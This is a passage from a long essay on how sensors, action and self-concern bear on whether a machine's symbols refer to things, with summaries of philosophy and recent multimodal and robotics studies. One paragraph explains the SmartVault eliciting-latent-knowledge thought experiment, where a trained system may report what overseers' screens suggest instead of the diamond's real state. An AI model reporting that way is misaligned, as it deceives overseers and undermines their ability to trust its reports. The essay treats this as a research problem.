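The engineer might be wrong. Suppose that all three sensors share an amplifier whose gain drifts between high and low, and that bad wiring makes the readings depend on the room only through this gain. The gain matches the room 75% of the time (high when warm, low when cold), which is a strength of 0.5. The thermometer matches the gain with a strength of 0.8, the camera with 0.6 and the floor pad with 0.4. The robot sees the same correlations as before and calculates the same strengths, but the cause it has recovered is the amplifier's gain. The thermometer's strength as a guide to the room is only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it is right 70% of the time. The camera is right 65% of the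 time and the floor pad 60%.

An obvious remedy is to add a sensor on a separate circuit. Suppose it is right about the room 80% of the time, a strength of 0.6. It correlates with the thermometer at 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24, with the camera at 0.18 and with the floor pad at 0.12. But a poor sensor attached to the amplifier, with a strength of 0.3, would produce the same correlations. The robot has no reason to suspect a second hidden cause, so it will conclude that the only sensor not attached to the amplifier is the least reliable of the four.

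A second new sensor of the same quality, on its own circuit, reveals the mistake, which no amount of data from the original three sensors could have done. If both new sensors were poor measures of the amplifier, they would correlate at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They actually correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because both respond to the room. No single cause fits all the correlations, so the robot has to posit two causes, which correlate with each other at 0.5. The robot still needs some reason to use the token WARM for one of these causes rather than the other.

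Philosophers distinguish the proximal cause of a reading, the nearest one, from the distal cause, the one farther away that the agent needs to know about. A long causal chain connects the weather to the robot's token, including the boiler, the air, the metal tip of the thermometer and the voltage in its wire. Comparing sensors rules out some of these links. The voltage in the thermometer's wire has no effect on the camera, so it can't explain why the two agree. The explanation must lie where their causal paths meet or farther out. Having several senses therefore answers some of the worry that a robot's concepts are only about its own inputs.

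But the chain continues beyond the meeting point. If the boiler is the only source of heat, the room is warm exactly when the boiler has been running, so a concept of the boiler having run fits every reading as well as a concept of warm air does. If the owner one day lights the oven with the boiler off, the room gets warm without the boiler, and the robot can then form two concepts. Its earlier readings don't determine which of them its old token WARM was about, because nothing it recorded before that day could have distinguished them.

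The SmartVault thought experiment, from research on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a trained model to report the information it has learned), raises a similar difficulty. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners check on the diamond through a camera. A thief could fool them by placing a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. A second camera and a scale under the diamond would each make the trick harder, but whatever sensors the owners install, some arrangement of the vault will produce the right readings with no diamond in it.

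The owners might instead ask the system whether the diamond is there, since its internal model of the vault could well include the theft. To train it to answer, they need examples with known answers, and they know the answers only through their sensors and what they can infer from them. A system that reports on the diamond will give the same answers in all those examples as a system that reports what a person watching the screens would believe. Extra sensors reduce the number of situations in which the two would differ without ever reducing it to zero. The thought experiment doesn't show that the system lacks a concept of the diamond. It takes for granted that the system may have one, and the trouble is that the training examples don't tie the owners' word "diamond" to that concept instead of to the look of a diamond on a screen. (Whether the system's goals concern the diamond or only the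 readings is a further question about how its designers train it.)

### What acting adds

If the robot can move and change things as well as watch, it can test some of the possibilities that watching leaves open. It can unplug the amplifier and see whether the readings from the separate circuits change. It can also switch on the oven while the boiler is off, without waiting for its owner to do so.

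Acting can also reveal facts about the world that no list of readings contains. *Discovering space* (2018) considers an agent that knows nothing about its body, its sensors or space. The only distinction it can draw is between sensory changes that occur when it sends motor commands and those that occur while its motor commands stay constant. It can then notice that some changes can happen either way. If a cup moves a metre away, its image shrinks, and the robot can compensate by rolling forward a metre, which returns the image to its former size.

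Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal used compensation to show how an agent could discover the dimensions of space, in a 2003 letter called *Is there something out there?*. The agent needs to count how many independent ways its sensory input can vary in three conditions. Let p be the number when only the body moves, e the number when only the surroundings change, and b the number when both do. If no movement of the body could compensate for a change in the surroundings, b would equal p + e. Every independent kind of compensation makes b smaller by one, because the two sources of change then overlap. Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, which documents a later reimplementation, writes the number of compensable movements as

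d = p + e − b.

In three-dimensional space, d should be 6, because a rigid body can slide in three independent directions and turn about three independent axes.

Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, tried this on the simulated head of a rat. The head had 40 light-sensitive cells in each eye, one sound sensor in each ear and eight whiskers, and its surroundings consisted of nine small light sources. A random mixing turned these 90 signals into 300 numbers before the program received them. The program acted through 300 motor outputs, and it was given no information about which inputs were visual or what any output did.

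The program first made small random movements while the lights stayed still, and found 14 independent ways for its input to vary. The head had 16 controls, but the pupil and eyelids of each eye both only change the amount of light coming in, so each pair counted as one. The program then held still while the lights moved, and found 27 variations, three for each of the nine lights. Together the two sets spanned only 35 dimensions, so they overlapped in 14 + 27 − 35 = 6. When the program issued the motor commands for these six dimensions, the rat's head moved rigidly through space, without the earlier random eye movements and blinks.

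A concept is more likely to survive a change of equipment if it depends on something other than the particular readings, as compensation does. Philipona and colleagues illustrate this with a light sensor of unknown design in a world that contains a single point of light. The readings depend on how the sensor works, but they are equal everywhere on a sphere around the light whatever the sensor's design. An agent that had learned this could keep what it knew after someone replaced the sensor, as long as the new one gave access to the same information. At least for spatial concepts, this is a good partial answer to Sahil's worry that an artificial agent's references will fail in new conditions.

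It is only a partial answer because the agent finds a structure, and different things can have the same structure. As the Neurorobotics Project points out, an agent can also compensate for a brighter light by half closing its eyes, so not every compensation is spatial. The rat's lights moved without changing in brightness, so such cases did not enter the count. *Space as an invention of biological organisms* (2013) goes further and argues that an agent could develop notions of space without any real physical space, because it needs only sensory changes that it can compensate for. The rat is an example, since its space was a set of equations in a computer. The experiment also did not deal with objects such as cups, though its designers described extracting objects from the relation between movement and sensation as their ultimate goal.

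In *Drinking from the firehose of experience* (2008), the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers proposed that a robot can hypothesise that things such as places, paths and objects exist, and keep the hypotheses that explain regularities in its sensing and moving. A pair of ordinary colour cameras delivers more than 440 million bits a second, so a poor hypothesis soon makes a wrong prediction. In one of his systems, a simulated robot explored by moving until it was equally distant from several obstacles, then following a path to the next such spot. Its symbol for a place, whatever that symbol was, was connected to the place by the robot's ability to return there reliably.

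This explains how a robot might acquire useful concepts without a programmer's help. The volume of data matters because it rules out so many rivals, but it can't rule out a rival that makes the same predictions. Kuipers also makes a slip in stating the conclusion when he writes that the robot's models of hypothetical entities serve as the referents of its symbols. A model of a cup is inside the robot, but the question was how the symbol could be about the cup.

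### Could the words refer to something else entirely?

Hilary Putnam argued that even unlimited data would not settle what our words refer to. He was attacking metaphysical realism, the view that the world is as it is regardless of how anyone represents it. On that view, as he explained in *Realism and Reason* (1977), a theory might be ideal by every test we have and still be false, since we might be brains in a vat. Putnam replied that we can always make an ideal theory true by choosing what its words refer to, and that nothing in the theory or the data prevents us from doing so.

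For example, a kitchen might contain only a white cup, a red lamp and a counter, with the cup standing on the counter. We can swap the cup and the lamp in the interpretation of the robot's language without changing the kitchen. CUP then refers to the lamp. WHITE applies to whatever the swap pairs with a white thing, so it applies to the lamp. STANDS-ON holds between two things if the object paired with the first stands on the object paired with the second, so it holds between the lamp and the counter. "The CUP is WHITE" and "the CUP STANDS-ON the counter" are both still true, though they are now about the lamp.

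The same thing happens with any rearrangement, or permutation, of any number of objects. Call the permutation π, and suppose a relation R originally held between a and b. Under the new interpretation, the names refer to π(a) and π(b), and the relation word stands for the set of all pairs (π(x), π(y)) for which R held between x and y. Each sentence is true under the new interpretation exactly when it was true under the old one, including sentences about the sensors, such as "when the camera faces the CUP, pixel 12 is bright". Another sensor gives the robot more true sentences, but the permutation keeps those true too. In the version that PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* summarises, "cat" might apply to cherries. Its editor, Tim Button, notes that Putnam did not himself accept that reference was so indeterminate. Putnam thought the metaphysical realist could not avoid this result.

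A causal theorist of reference would answer that the robot's token refers to the cup rather than the lamp because cups cause the robot to use it and the lamp doesn't. Putnam replied that this answer is "just more theory", meaning that it only adds another sentence to be interpreted. The permutation can reinterpret the word "cause" in "cups cause CUP tokens" along with everything else. If "cause" now stands for some other relation that links the lamp to the tokens, the sentence is still true.

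Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that Putnam had misunderstood the causal theorist's proposal. The proposal is that a correct interpretation must actually respect the causal links. Putnam treats it as the much weaker requirement that a correct interpretation must make a sentence about causal links true. Reinterpreting the word "cause" in the robot's database doesn't rewire its camera, which still responds to the cup. Putnam can always ask what the words of the causal theory refer to, and ask the same about any answer he gets. Lewis thought that this let Putnam avoid losing the argument but was no evidence that the causal theory was false.

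Lewis seems right, and his distinction helps explain what a sensor contributes. A sensor gives the robot readings and also connects it causally to things. Putnam's argument shows that even all possible readings wouldn't fix what the robot's tokens refer to, but it doesn't show that the causal connection can't do so. Describing sensors as supplying "more information" therefore understates what they contribute.

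Lewis thought the deeper lesson of Putnam's argument was that what we say and think doesn't settle what we refer to, or even how reference gets settled. If words referred through causal links only because speakers intended them to, that intention would be another thought, which a permutation could also reinterpret. Similarly, care can't settle what the robot refers to by itself if caring about the cup is just another state inside the robot. Something else would have to make that state about the cup and not the lamp. Sahil's notion of integration may avoid this problem, because the fit between an agent's cares and its body is a relation and not just another thought.

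Lewis did not rely on causal links. He thought the causal theory worked often but not always, and he preferred to treat causal facts as part of the descriptions that speakers associate with words. By his own account, such descriptions are just more theory, so he needed something else to rule out the bad interpretations. On the view he adapted from G. H. Merrill, most classes we could define are arbitrary, and only a few follow real similarities and differences in the world. Words refer to one of those few unless there is a good reason to pick a more arbitrary one.

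For Lewis, this fitness, or eligibility, comes in degrees. He managed to refer to the single object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, but that object is a poor candidate for reference. Silver things form a better class than metal things, which form a better class than green things, and grue things form a worse class still. ("Grue" is a philosopher's invented word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise.) The right interpretation balances making the speaker's beliefs true against giving the words eligible referents. Lewis's constraint would rule out a wild permutation under which CUP stands for a jumble of lamps, cherries and shoes.

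If Lewis is right, the world rules out those interpretations, not sensors or care, and the robot benefits without having to detect anything. Other philosophers find this too convenient. Williams (2005) defends the proposal against the charge that it is ad hoc, but finds that it has severe limitations. Van Fraassen, in *Putnam's Paradox* (an article that shares Lewis's title), resists the position, which he calls "anti-nominalism" because it requires a real division between natural and arbitrary classes. A more practical limitation for the robot is that eligibility rules out cherries and grue but does much less to choose between neighbouring links in one causal chain, since warm air, a running boiler and the gain of an amplifier are all reasonable things to have a concept of.

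### Concepts that different agents would share

Lewis gave no way of calculating which classes are natural. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offer a statistical condition that may serve some of the same purposes as naturalness. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world but may explain them by different hidden variables ("latents") in their models. They ask when Alice can be sure that, whatever latent Bob uses, its value determines the value of hers.

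They answer that Alice's variable has to satisfy two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that the two parts of the world are independent given the variable, as the robot's sensor readings were independent given the temperature. Redundancy means that the variable's value can be worked out from either part alone. A variable that satisfies both is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. Anyone can estimate it accurately from one small region, and once they know it, the detailed motion of the molecules there gives no further information about the molecules in a distant region.

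These conditions are sufficient because Bob's variable has to account for everything the two parts of the world have in common. That includes Alice's variable, which can be read off from either part, so Bob's variable must determine hers. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use the complete state of either part as his hidden variable, and Alice's guarantee has to cover that choice, so each part must determine her variable by itself. Wentworth and Lorell also show that if the conditions hold approximately, the guarantee also holds approximately.

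In the room with three sensors, mediation holds but redundancy fails. Whether the room is warm is one bit of information. The robot still lacks 0.47 of that bit after a thermometer reading, and 0.88 after a floor pad reading. So warmth is not a natural latent over single readings, and an agent with a different model might have no variable that matches it. If the robot instead has two banks of 500 sensors, each right only 70% of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote in either bank is almost certain to be right, and warmth becomes very nearly a natural latent between the two banks. Wentworth and Lorell similarly treat a thousand rolls of a die of unknown bias as two batches of 500. This may be the best argument for adding sensors. With enough of them, the robot's concept becomes one that any other agent would also have, in some form, if it predicted the same readings and fully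 explained how the two banks were related.

The result could also help keep reference stable when theories change. If a scientist's concept is a natural latent, then any later theory that makes the same predictions and fully explains the connections between the observations will contain a variable that determines it, so a concept like temperature could survive a revolution in physics. But the agents have to agree on how to divide the world into observable parts, and for many divisions no natural latent exists. Even when one does, the agents have to find out which words go with which latents.

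The theorem relates Alice's variable to Bob's, but does not show whether either of them is about the right thing. If both banks of sensors run through the bad amplifier, the natural latent between them is the amplifier's gain. Two robots wired this way could translate each other's word for "warm" perfectly, and both could still be wrong about whether the room is warm a quarter of the time.

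## What have language models and robots gained from extra senses?

The calculations about thermometers and amplifiers assumed a learner that makes the best possible use of every reading. Trained models and robots don't always do that. Some have improved a good deal after gaining cameras or touch sensors, some have made little use of the new input, and a few have got worse.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

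Psychologists have asked people to rate words on many scales, such as how exciting a flower is, how much they experience it by smelling, and how much by moving their torso. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) put the same questions about 4,442 words to four language models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys, one with 829 participants and one with 3,500.

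Seven of the 18 scales covered qualities such as size and emotional arousal, and mentioned no particular sense or movement. Six were about the senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and five were about moving parts of the body. For each model and scale, Xu and colleagues checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 cases on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales, and 2 of 20 on the movement scales.

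GPT-4 produced all six of the good results on senses and movement. To find out whether images explained this, Xu and colleagues correlated human ratings on each scale with human ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easily people can picture a thing and 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 tended to improve most over GPT-3.5 on the scales closest to sight. Closeness to sight accounted for 70% of the variation in that improvement, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

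Other figures in the study make vision a less convincing cause, though still a plausible one. GPT-4 also improved on taste, which is almost unrelated to sight in the human ratings. GPT-3.5's agreement with people about taste fell short by 2.79 standard deviations, and GPT-4's by only 0.05. Gemini gained little even on the visual scale, where its shortfall was 1.79 against PaLM's 2.10. GPT-4 probably differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of vision because they had limited access to training details.

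A model can also get better at such ratings without any new sense. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that another team substantially improved models' performance by training them further on some of the human sensory ratings. How well a model seems to do also depends on the task. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts instead of rating them, and their answers differed from people's by a large and consistent margin. Yet the models in Xu and colleagues' study had done best on abstract qualities.

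These ratings are weak evidence for or against reference. A model can score well by predicting what people report, and someone who badly misjudges how much other people notice the smell of roses can still talk about roses.

### How a model links a word to an object

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked inside language models for links between words and objects. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcripts include notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from its mother. Each word had two unrelated code numbers, one for the notes and one for speech, so a model began training with no link between the "book" in the scene and the spoken word "book".

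To test a model, Wu and colleagues gave it a scene with a book in it and the start of a spoken sentence, "I love this". They measured how probable the model made the spoken word "book", and then repeated the test with a toy or some other object in the scene. The gain from having the right object there was

G = log P(word | matching object) − log P(word | different object),

averaged over 100 nouns, with ten contexts and 99 substitute objects for each.

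G rose during training in transformers, the design behind most language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2. It barely rose in LSTMs, an older kind of network. Early in training, the words that gained most were mostly those that often appeared near their objects in the transcripts. That relationship later weakened while G kept rising, so how often tokens occur together cannot explain the whole effect.

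Wu and colleagues then traced the effect to attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the input to another. About seven heads on average, mostly in the middle layers, carried information from the object in the scene to the point where the model was about to produce the word. Switching them off raised the model's surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right word) from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads left it almost unchanged at 4.76.

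A written note about a book is still text, and Wu and colleagues accept that this part of their work can be read as a study of how symbols connect to other symbols. They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. An image encoder that had never trained on text turned each photograph into patches. For the mismatched cases, an image generator painted over the object. The effect was somewhat smaller but still clear. Late in training, switching off the heads that read from the object's patches raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11.

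This is good evidence that a model given images can form something like Harnad's connections by itself, because nobody labelled the patches and the training rewarded only predicting the next word. But a link between image patches and words is only sensorimotor grounding in Coelho Mollo and Millière's sense, so the experiment can't show whether the word is about books or about a certain visual appearance.

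### Does the model use the picture?

In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested what images add by giving four leading models from 2025 six widely used visual exams, with and without the pictures. Without the pictures, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. When the researchers asked a wider group of models about pictures that weren't there, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray test, and it outscored the leading multimodal models and human radiologists on questions it hadn't seen.

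Newer models may cope better with a missing picture, but an exam question that a system can answer without the image still does not test its sight. Similarly, Lan (2026) found in *Seeing without Looking* that removing a substantial part of the image data lowered open models' scores on a popular test only slightly.

Scores on harder visual tests have risen. *ZeroBench* is a set of visual problems chosen because leading models could not solve any of them. A year later, the best scores were 19% of problems solved at least once in five attempts and 6% solved in all five. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) in November 2026 with 64%. That test uses scientific images, and models can run code and inspect the images with tools. These scores don't separate what a model got from the image and what it already knew.

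A better way to separate them is to alter a picture so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fifth leg to a puma and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and similarly altered flags, chessboards and other familiar things. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones they averaged 17%, and about three quarters of their answers would have been right for the original. The average would be about 11% without the optical illusions, which had yes-or-no questions that a model could get half right by guessing.

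The image encoders' output contained information about the extra legs, but the models' answers didn't reflect it. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on that output, and it got 95% of the leg counts right.

More recent models do better. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures. The models' average accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones, compared with 98.9% and 97.5% for people who saw each picture for a few seconds. When models got an altered picture wrong, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. They were more likely to do this when an animal was missing a part, such as a leg, than when it had an extra one, such as a tail.

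Both of those companies have since released newer models, and Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off for the main test. Turning reasoning on in four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only about four points, as did warning the models that some pictures had been edited. Vo and colleagues had found that showing a model examples of altered animals did not help, but *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) suggests that such examples can help.

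The problem also varies by subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), altering the pictures lowered the older GPT-5's score from 93% to 15% on counting and from 61% to 32% on medical images, but raised it from 73% to 85% on industrial images. It would therefore be wrong to say that these models ignore images in every subject.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, investigated what decides between the image and prior knowledge. One of their pictures shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a model would expect a parrot. Across eleven open models, the image won in 64% to 82% of such conflicts. They fitted each model's choices with the equation

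log-odds that the image wins = a log τ − bπ + c,

where τ measures how clear the image is and π how strongly the model favours the expected answer when it sees no image. For LLaVA-1.5, one of the open models, a was 0.31. Blurring that cut τ to a tenth of its value would therefore lower the log-odds by about 0.7, turning an even chance for the image into about one in three. A stronger expectation also lowered the image's chances in almost every model.

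Some of this is sensible, since anyone looking at a very blurred bird on a pirate's shoulder should guess that it is a parrot. But the models often chose the expected answer even when the picture was clear. The equation also accounted for only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases.

When models did follow the image, they usually relied on the relevant part of it. Removing the colour from the eagle, or from whatever object was unexpected, shifted most models towards the expected answer. Removing it from an equally large area elsewhere made almost no difference. Vankadaru and DuTell found a similar pattern in a related test of three models from late 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. These models still gave the image's answer 83% to 91% of the time when they saw only the part with the unexpected object, but 30% to 51% of the time when they saw a random part of the same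 size.

Vankadaru and DuTell's results conflict with those of the two earlier studies on whether an object's surroundings mislead a model. Vo and colleagues found that removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, and Alzahrani and colleagues gained about four points by blurring everything except the parts to be counted. But when Vankadaru and DuTell cropped the picture to the object, the success rate with images fell in seven of the nine models they tested this way. The tasks may explain the difference. A model that recognises a puma can skip counting its legs, but naming an eagle has no similar shortcut, and the surroundings may help a model identify it.

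The altered pictures test whether a model's answer refers to the particular animal shown, which is a narrower question than whether its words have meaning. A model that says a five-legged puma has four legs may still use "puma" to refer to pumas, as it might if it had learned the word from text alone, but its phrase "this animal" may not refer to the puma in the picture. If the model would have given the same answer whatever the picture showed, the picture did not connect the answer to that animal. On the evidence from late 2026, the best models usually make that connection, although they can fail when a familiar object has an unfamiliar feature.

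### Robots with a sense of touch

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It can have trouble with tasks that depend on contact, because a camera may not show how hard two things are pressing together. An eraser moving across a blackboard looks much the same whether it is removing the chalk or barely touching the board.

*A2I-VLA* (2026) describes one such system, which has force and touch sensing, and compares it on three real tasks with π0.5, a widely used model that relies on cameras. The new system succeeded in 95% of trials and π0.5 in 70%. On the task of fitting a ring onto a shaft, the success rates were 100% and 85%, a difference of three trials out of 20. On the hardest task, they were 85% and 45%.

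This comparison changes the software as well as the sensors, so it can't show that touch alone made the difference. ForceVLA, a third system in the same study, could also sense force but scored only 50% on the hardest task. A robot evidently needs a good way to use the sensor as well as the sensor itself.

*VT-WAM* (2026) reports results on three tasks that involved moving against a surface. OmniVTLA, which receives touch readings as one more input when it chooses a movement, succeeded 33% of the time, slightly less than the camera-only π0.5 at 37%. VT-WAM, which also learns to predict how its touch sensor will deform as the robot moves, succeeded 82% of the time. Fast-WAM makes predictions too, but only about what the camera will see.

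| System | Use of touch | Surface tasks | Plug, card and tube tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVTLA | An input for choosing movements | 33% | 38% |
| Fast-WAM | None; predicts images | 57% | 33% |
| VT-WAM | Predicts changes in touch | 82% | 62% |

Fast-WAM, which has no sense of touch, did better than OmniVTLA on the surface tasks, so prediction seems to help even without touch. It did slightly worse at inserting a plug or a tube and at swiping a card. Combining touch and prediction worked best on both sets of tasks. These systems differ in other ways, but the results fit the idea that a robot gets more from a sense when its training makes it learn how that sense's readings change as it moves. The simulated rat discovered the dimensions of space this way too.

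Other teams have found different ways to make a robot use touch. The system in *Feeling the Unexpected* (2026) has a gate that adjusts how much the touch signal affects its movements at each stage of a task. On five tasks, it improved average performance by 34.6% over other systems, and its best result was 86.7%. In *VTAM* (2026), the robot has to predict an estimate of contact force along with its next movement. The stated purpose of the force prediction is to encourage the robot to use touch.

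*Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) describes the faults that such methods address. Some robot policies (learned rules that turn what a robot senses into what it does) cannot make small enough corrections, and others fail to respond to contact forces. The paper's own method trains for finer movements and gives the policy a structured history of recent forces. In almost 2,500 real trials, it raised average success on five tasks to 66%, from 41% for the best earlier method. This test is much larger than one with 20 trials per task, and its result is a reason for caution about success rates near 100%.

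Touch clearly helps robots in a way that a defender of sensors would expect. A camera can miss some effects of contact, and a robot that responds to them can tell an eraser pressed firmly against the board from one that is only moving over it. The robot's internal states then depend on one more feature of the world. But a policy can also receive touch readings without using them, much as the count of the puma's legs went unused in the image encoder.

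### When another input makes a robot worse

An extra input can make a program perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) gives the example of two programs that learn to drive by copying an expert. One sees only the road, and the other also sees a dashboard light that comes on whenever the car brakes. The second program can match the expert's recorded braking very well by braking whenever the light is on. But when it drives by itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The program that sees only the road has to learn when to brake from the road itself, and it drives better.

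De Haan and colleagues proposed training policies that use different sets of inputs, then running targeted experiments to find out which set the expert relied on. They saw causal confusion in natural settings but tested their remedy only in simpler, artificial ones. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses a more specific version of the problem, in which a robot that can see its recent history often learns to repeat its last action because experts usually continue what they are doing. Since the researchers knew which input was misleading, they could correct for it without letting the robot experiment.

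Hiding inputs can help too. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varied the starting conditions to identify misleading inputs and then masked them. On two simple simulated control tasks, the resulting policy did nearly as well as one with hand-picked inputs, while a policy with all the inputs struggled. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of where people look to train a program to attend to the same things.

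The problem remains unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several recent forms of it, including robots that associate their movements with a particular camera angle and ignore the instruction. According to the paper, only one fix has been shown to work for more than one form, the expensive method of asking an expert for corrections while the robot acts. In one case the paper discusses, copying an input is the exact solution to the training problem, so more data can't remove the shortcut. Some researchers attribute these failures to a mismatch between the situations in training and those a robot creates by acting, rather than to confusion about causes.

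*CIVIL* (2025) gives an example directly relevant to reference. Suppose someone teaches a robot to make coffee, and the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl. During training, it will grasp the cup every time, as reliably as a robot that looks at the cup. If the owner then moves the bowl, the first robot will reach for the wrong place.

As with the boiler and the warm room, the successes in training don't show whether the robot's internal state was about the bowl or the cup. A few demonstrations with the bowl somewhere else would help distinguish the two, but a depth sensor that also measured the bowl would not. Tests that move the bowl, or put an eagle where a parrot should be, are therefore much better evidence of what the state refers to than tests that only count successes.

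### Why these results do not measure care

Sahil could find some support in the pictures of pumas. A model whose encoder registers five legs but which answers four looks insensitive by his definition, because what it registers doesn't change its answer. The remedies fit his account less well. Alzahrani and colleagues improved the models' answers by strengthening their attention to the parts they had to count, and VT-WAM's designers made touch useful by having the robot predict it. Neither remedy gave a machine anything to lose, so a reading can affect what a system does, and in the right way, without the system caring about anything in Sahil's sense.

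The results also suggest that adding sensors isn't enough. In the robot studies, people chose the task, supplied the demonstrations and often added a training exercise to make the robot use its new sense. Demski's map-like care, the accurate tracking of things, may arise easily as systems become more capable. But the policies that failed to respond to contact forces show that it doesn't arise automatically when the information is available.

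None of these experiments varied blueprint-like care, which means acting to make the world a certain way. The researchers gave robots with and without touch the same task and compared how often each succeeded. Using the same task is right for measuring skill, but it means the experiments can't show whether touch changed what a robot was trying to achieve. The word ratings have a similar limit, because a model can accurately predict how strongly people feel hunger in their bodies without being hungry.

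To test whether a robot cares about something, an experimenter would have to leave the goal unstated. A robot might be wiping a counter when a cup starts to slide towards the edge, although nobody has mentioned the cup or shown the robot how to save one. If adding a touch sensor made the robot more likely to reach for the cup, the sensor would at least have changed which outcomes the robot acts to bring about. This would still be weak evidence of care if the robot had learned from videos of people catching things, since it might only be imitating them.

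## What is self-concern, and why might meaning depend on it?

An agent has self-concern if it is organised so that it acts to preserve its own existence and condition. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has a simple form of self-concern, while a kitchen robot that keeps wiping the counter as its motor burns out has none. Some philosophers and biologists think that self-concern explains why creatures care about anything, and that a creature's internal states would mean nothing without it.

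In 1979, the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was discussing whether programs could understand ordinary language, and he argued that a reader has to care about who it is, as something that lasts through time, before it can understand what guilt or self-respect means to the people in a story. On this view, a program might work out that the customer in Searle's restaurant story never ate his burned hamburger and still not understand why he stormed out.

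Haugeland had in mind a self with a reputation and a life to lead. A more general argument traces care back to something that bacteria have too:

1. A living thing has to keep acting in order to go on existing.
2. Things around it therefore matter to it, because they help or harm it.
3. Because things matter to it, there is a standard by which its states and responses can be right or wrong.
4. Without such a standard, a state can correlate with something in the world but cannot mean it.

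These steps show at most that self-preservation is one source of meaning. To conclude that a machine's sensor readings mean nothing, we would also have to assume that self-preservation is the only source.

### Torpedoes and organisms

The first half of this argument comes largely from work the philosopher Hans Jonas published in the 1960s. He considered a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship. It can sense and move, and it corrects its course using its latest sensor reading, so an observer might say it is trying to hit the ship. Jonas asked whether the torpedo was the kind of whole that could have a purpose of its own.

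Froese and Ziemke (2009) build on Jonas's answer in *Enactive artificial intelligence*. Jonas pointed out that a machine such as a torpedo exists whether or not it is running. But for an organism, "to be going is its very existence". It has to keep taking in food and rebuilding itself, or it dies. Jonas concluded that an organism is concerned with existing and a torpedo is not.

The need for food also explains why an organism has to deal with the world. An organism constantly replaces its matter, so it doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but it always needs new ones from outside. Jonas called this "needful freedom". A computationalist could accept the freedom, since a program doesn't depend on particular atoms either, but a program doesn't have to keep taking in new matter.

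The contrast is less sharp than Jonas made it. Fertility clinics store frozen human embryos for years with almost no chemical activity, and many later develop normally. A hovering drone will crash if it stops running. A defender of Jonas could reply that the embryo built itself and will resume doing so, whereas the drone never made its own rotors. That reply is reasonable, but it means the important difference is that organisms make themselves, not that they have to keep going.

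Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela emphasised this difference in 2002. They drew on Kant, who described an organism as both cause and effect of itself. A tree's leaves, for example, feed the trunk that produces them. Kant thought people had to describe organisms in terms of purposes but could never explain those purposes scientifically. Weber and Varela thought biologists now could, using the idea of autopoiesis, which Varela and Humberto Maturana introduced in the 1970s. An autopoietic system continually produces the parts that produce it. In a cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, which holds the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. Weber and Varela argued that such a system has a purpose of its own, and that events are good or bad for it depending on whether they help it continue.

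Ezequiel Di Paolo applied these ideas to robots. A robot's movements change what it senses, and what it senses changes how it moves. Di Paolo argued that this closed sensorimotor loop "does not fully solve the problem of meaning in AI", because a robot can have one without caring about what it is doing. He was responding to the many roboticists who expected the loop to give a robot's internal states meaning.

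Froese and Ziemke argue that adding needs to the robot's program doesn't solve the problem either. They discuss a robot with two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. These inputs affect its behaviour, but they think the robot has desires only in a metaphorical sense, because the inputs just complicate the rule that connects its sensors to its motors. That can't be the whole explanation, since an animal's hunger also changes how it responds to what it senses. If hunger is different in an animal, the difference must be that the animal's survival depends on responding to it.

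### Autonomy and adaptivity

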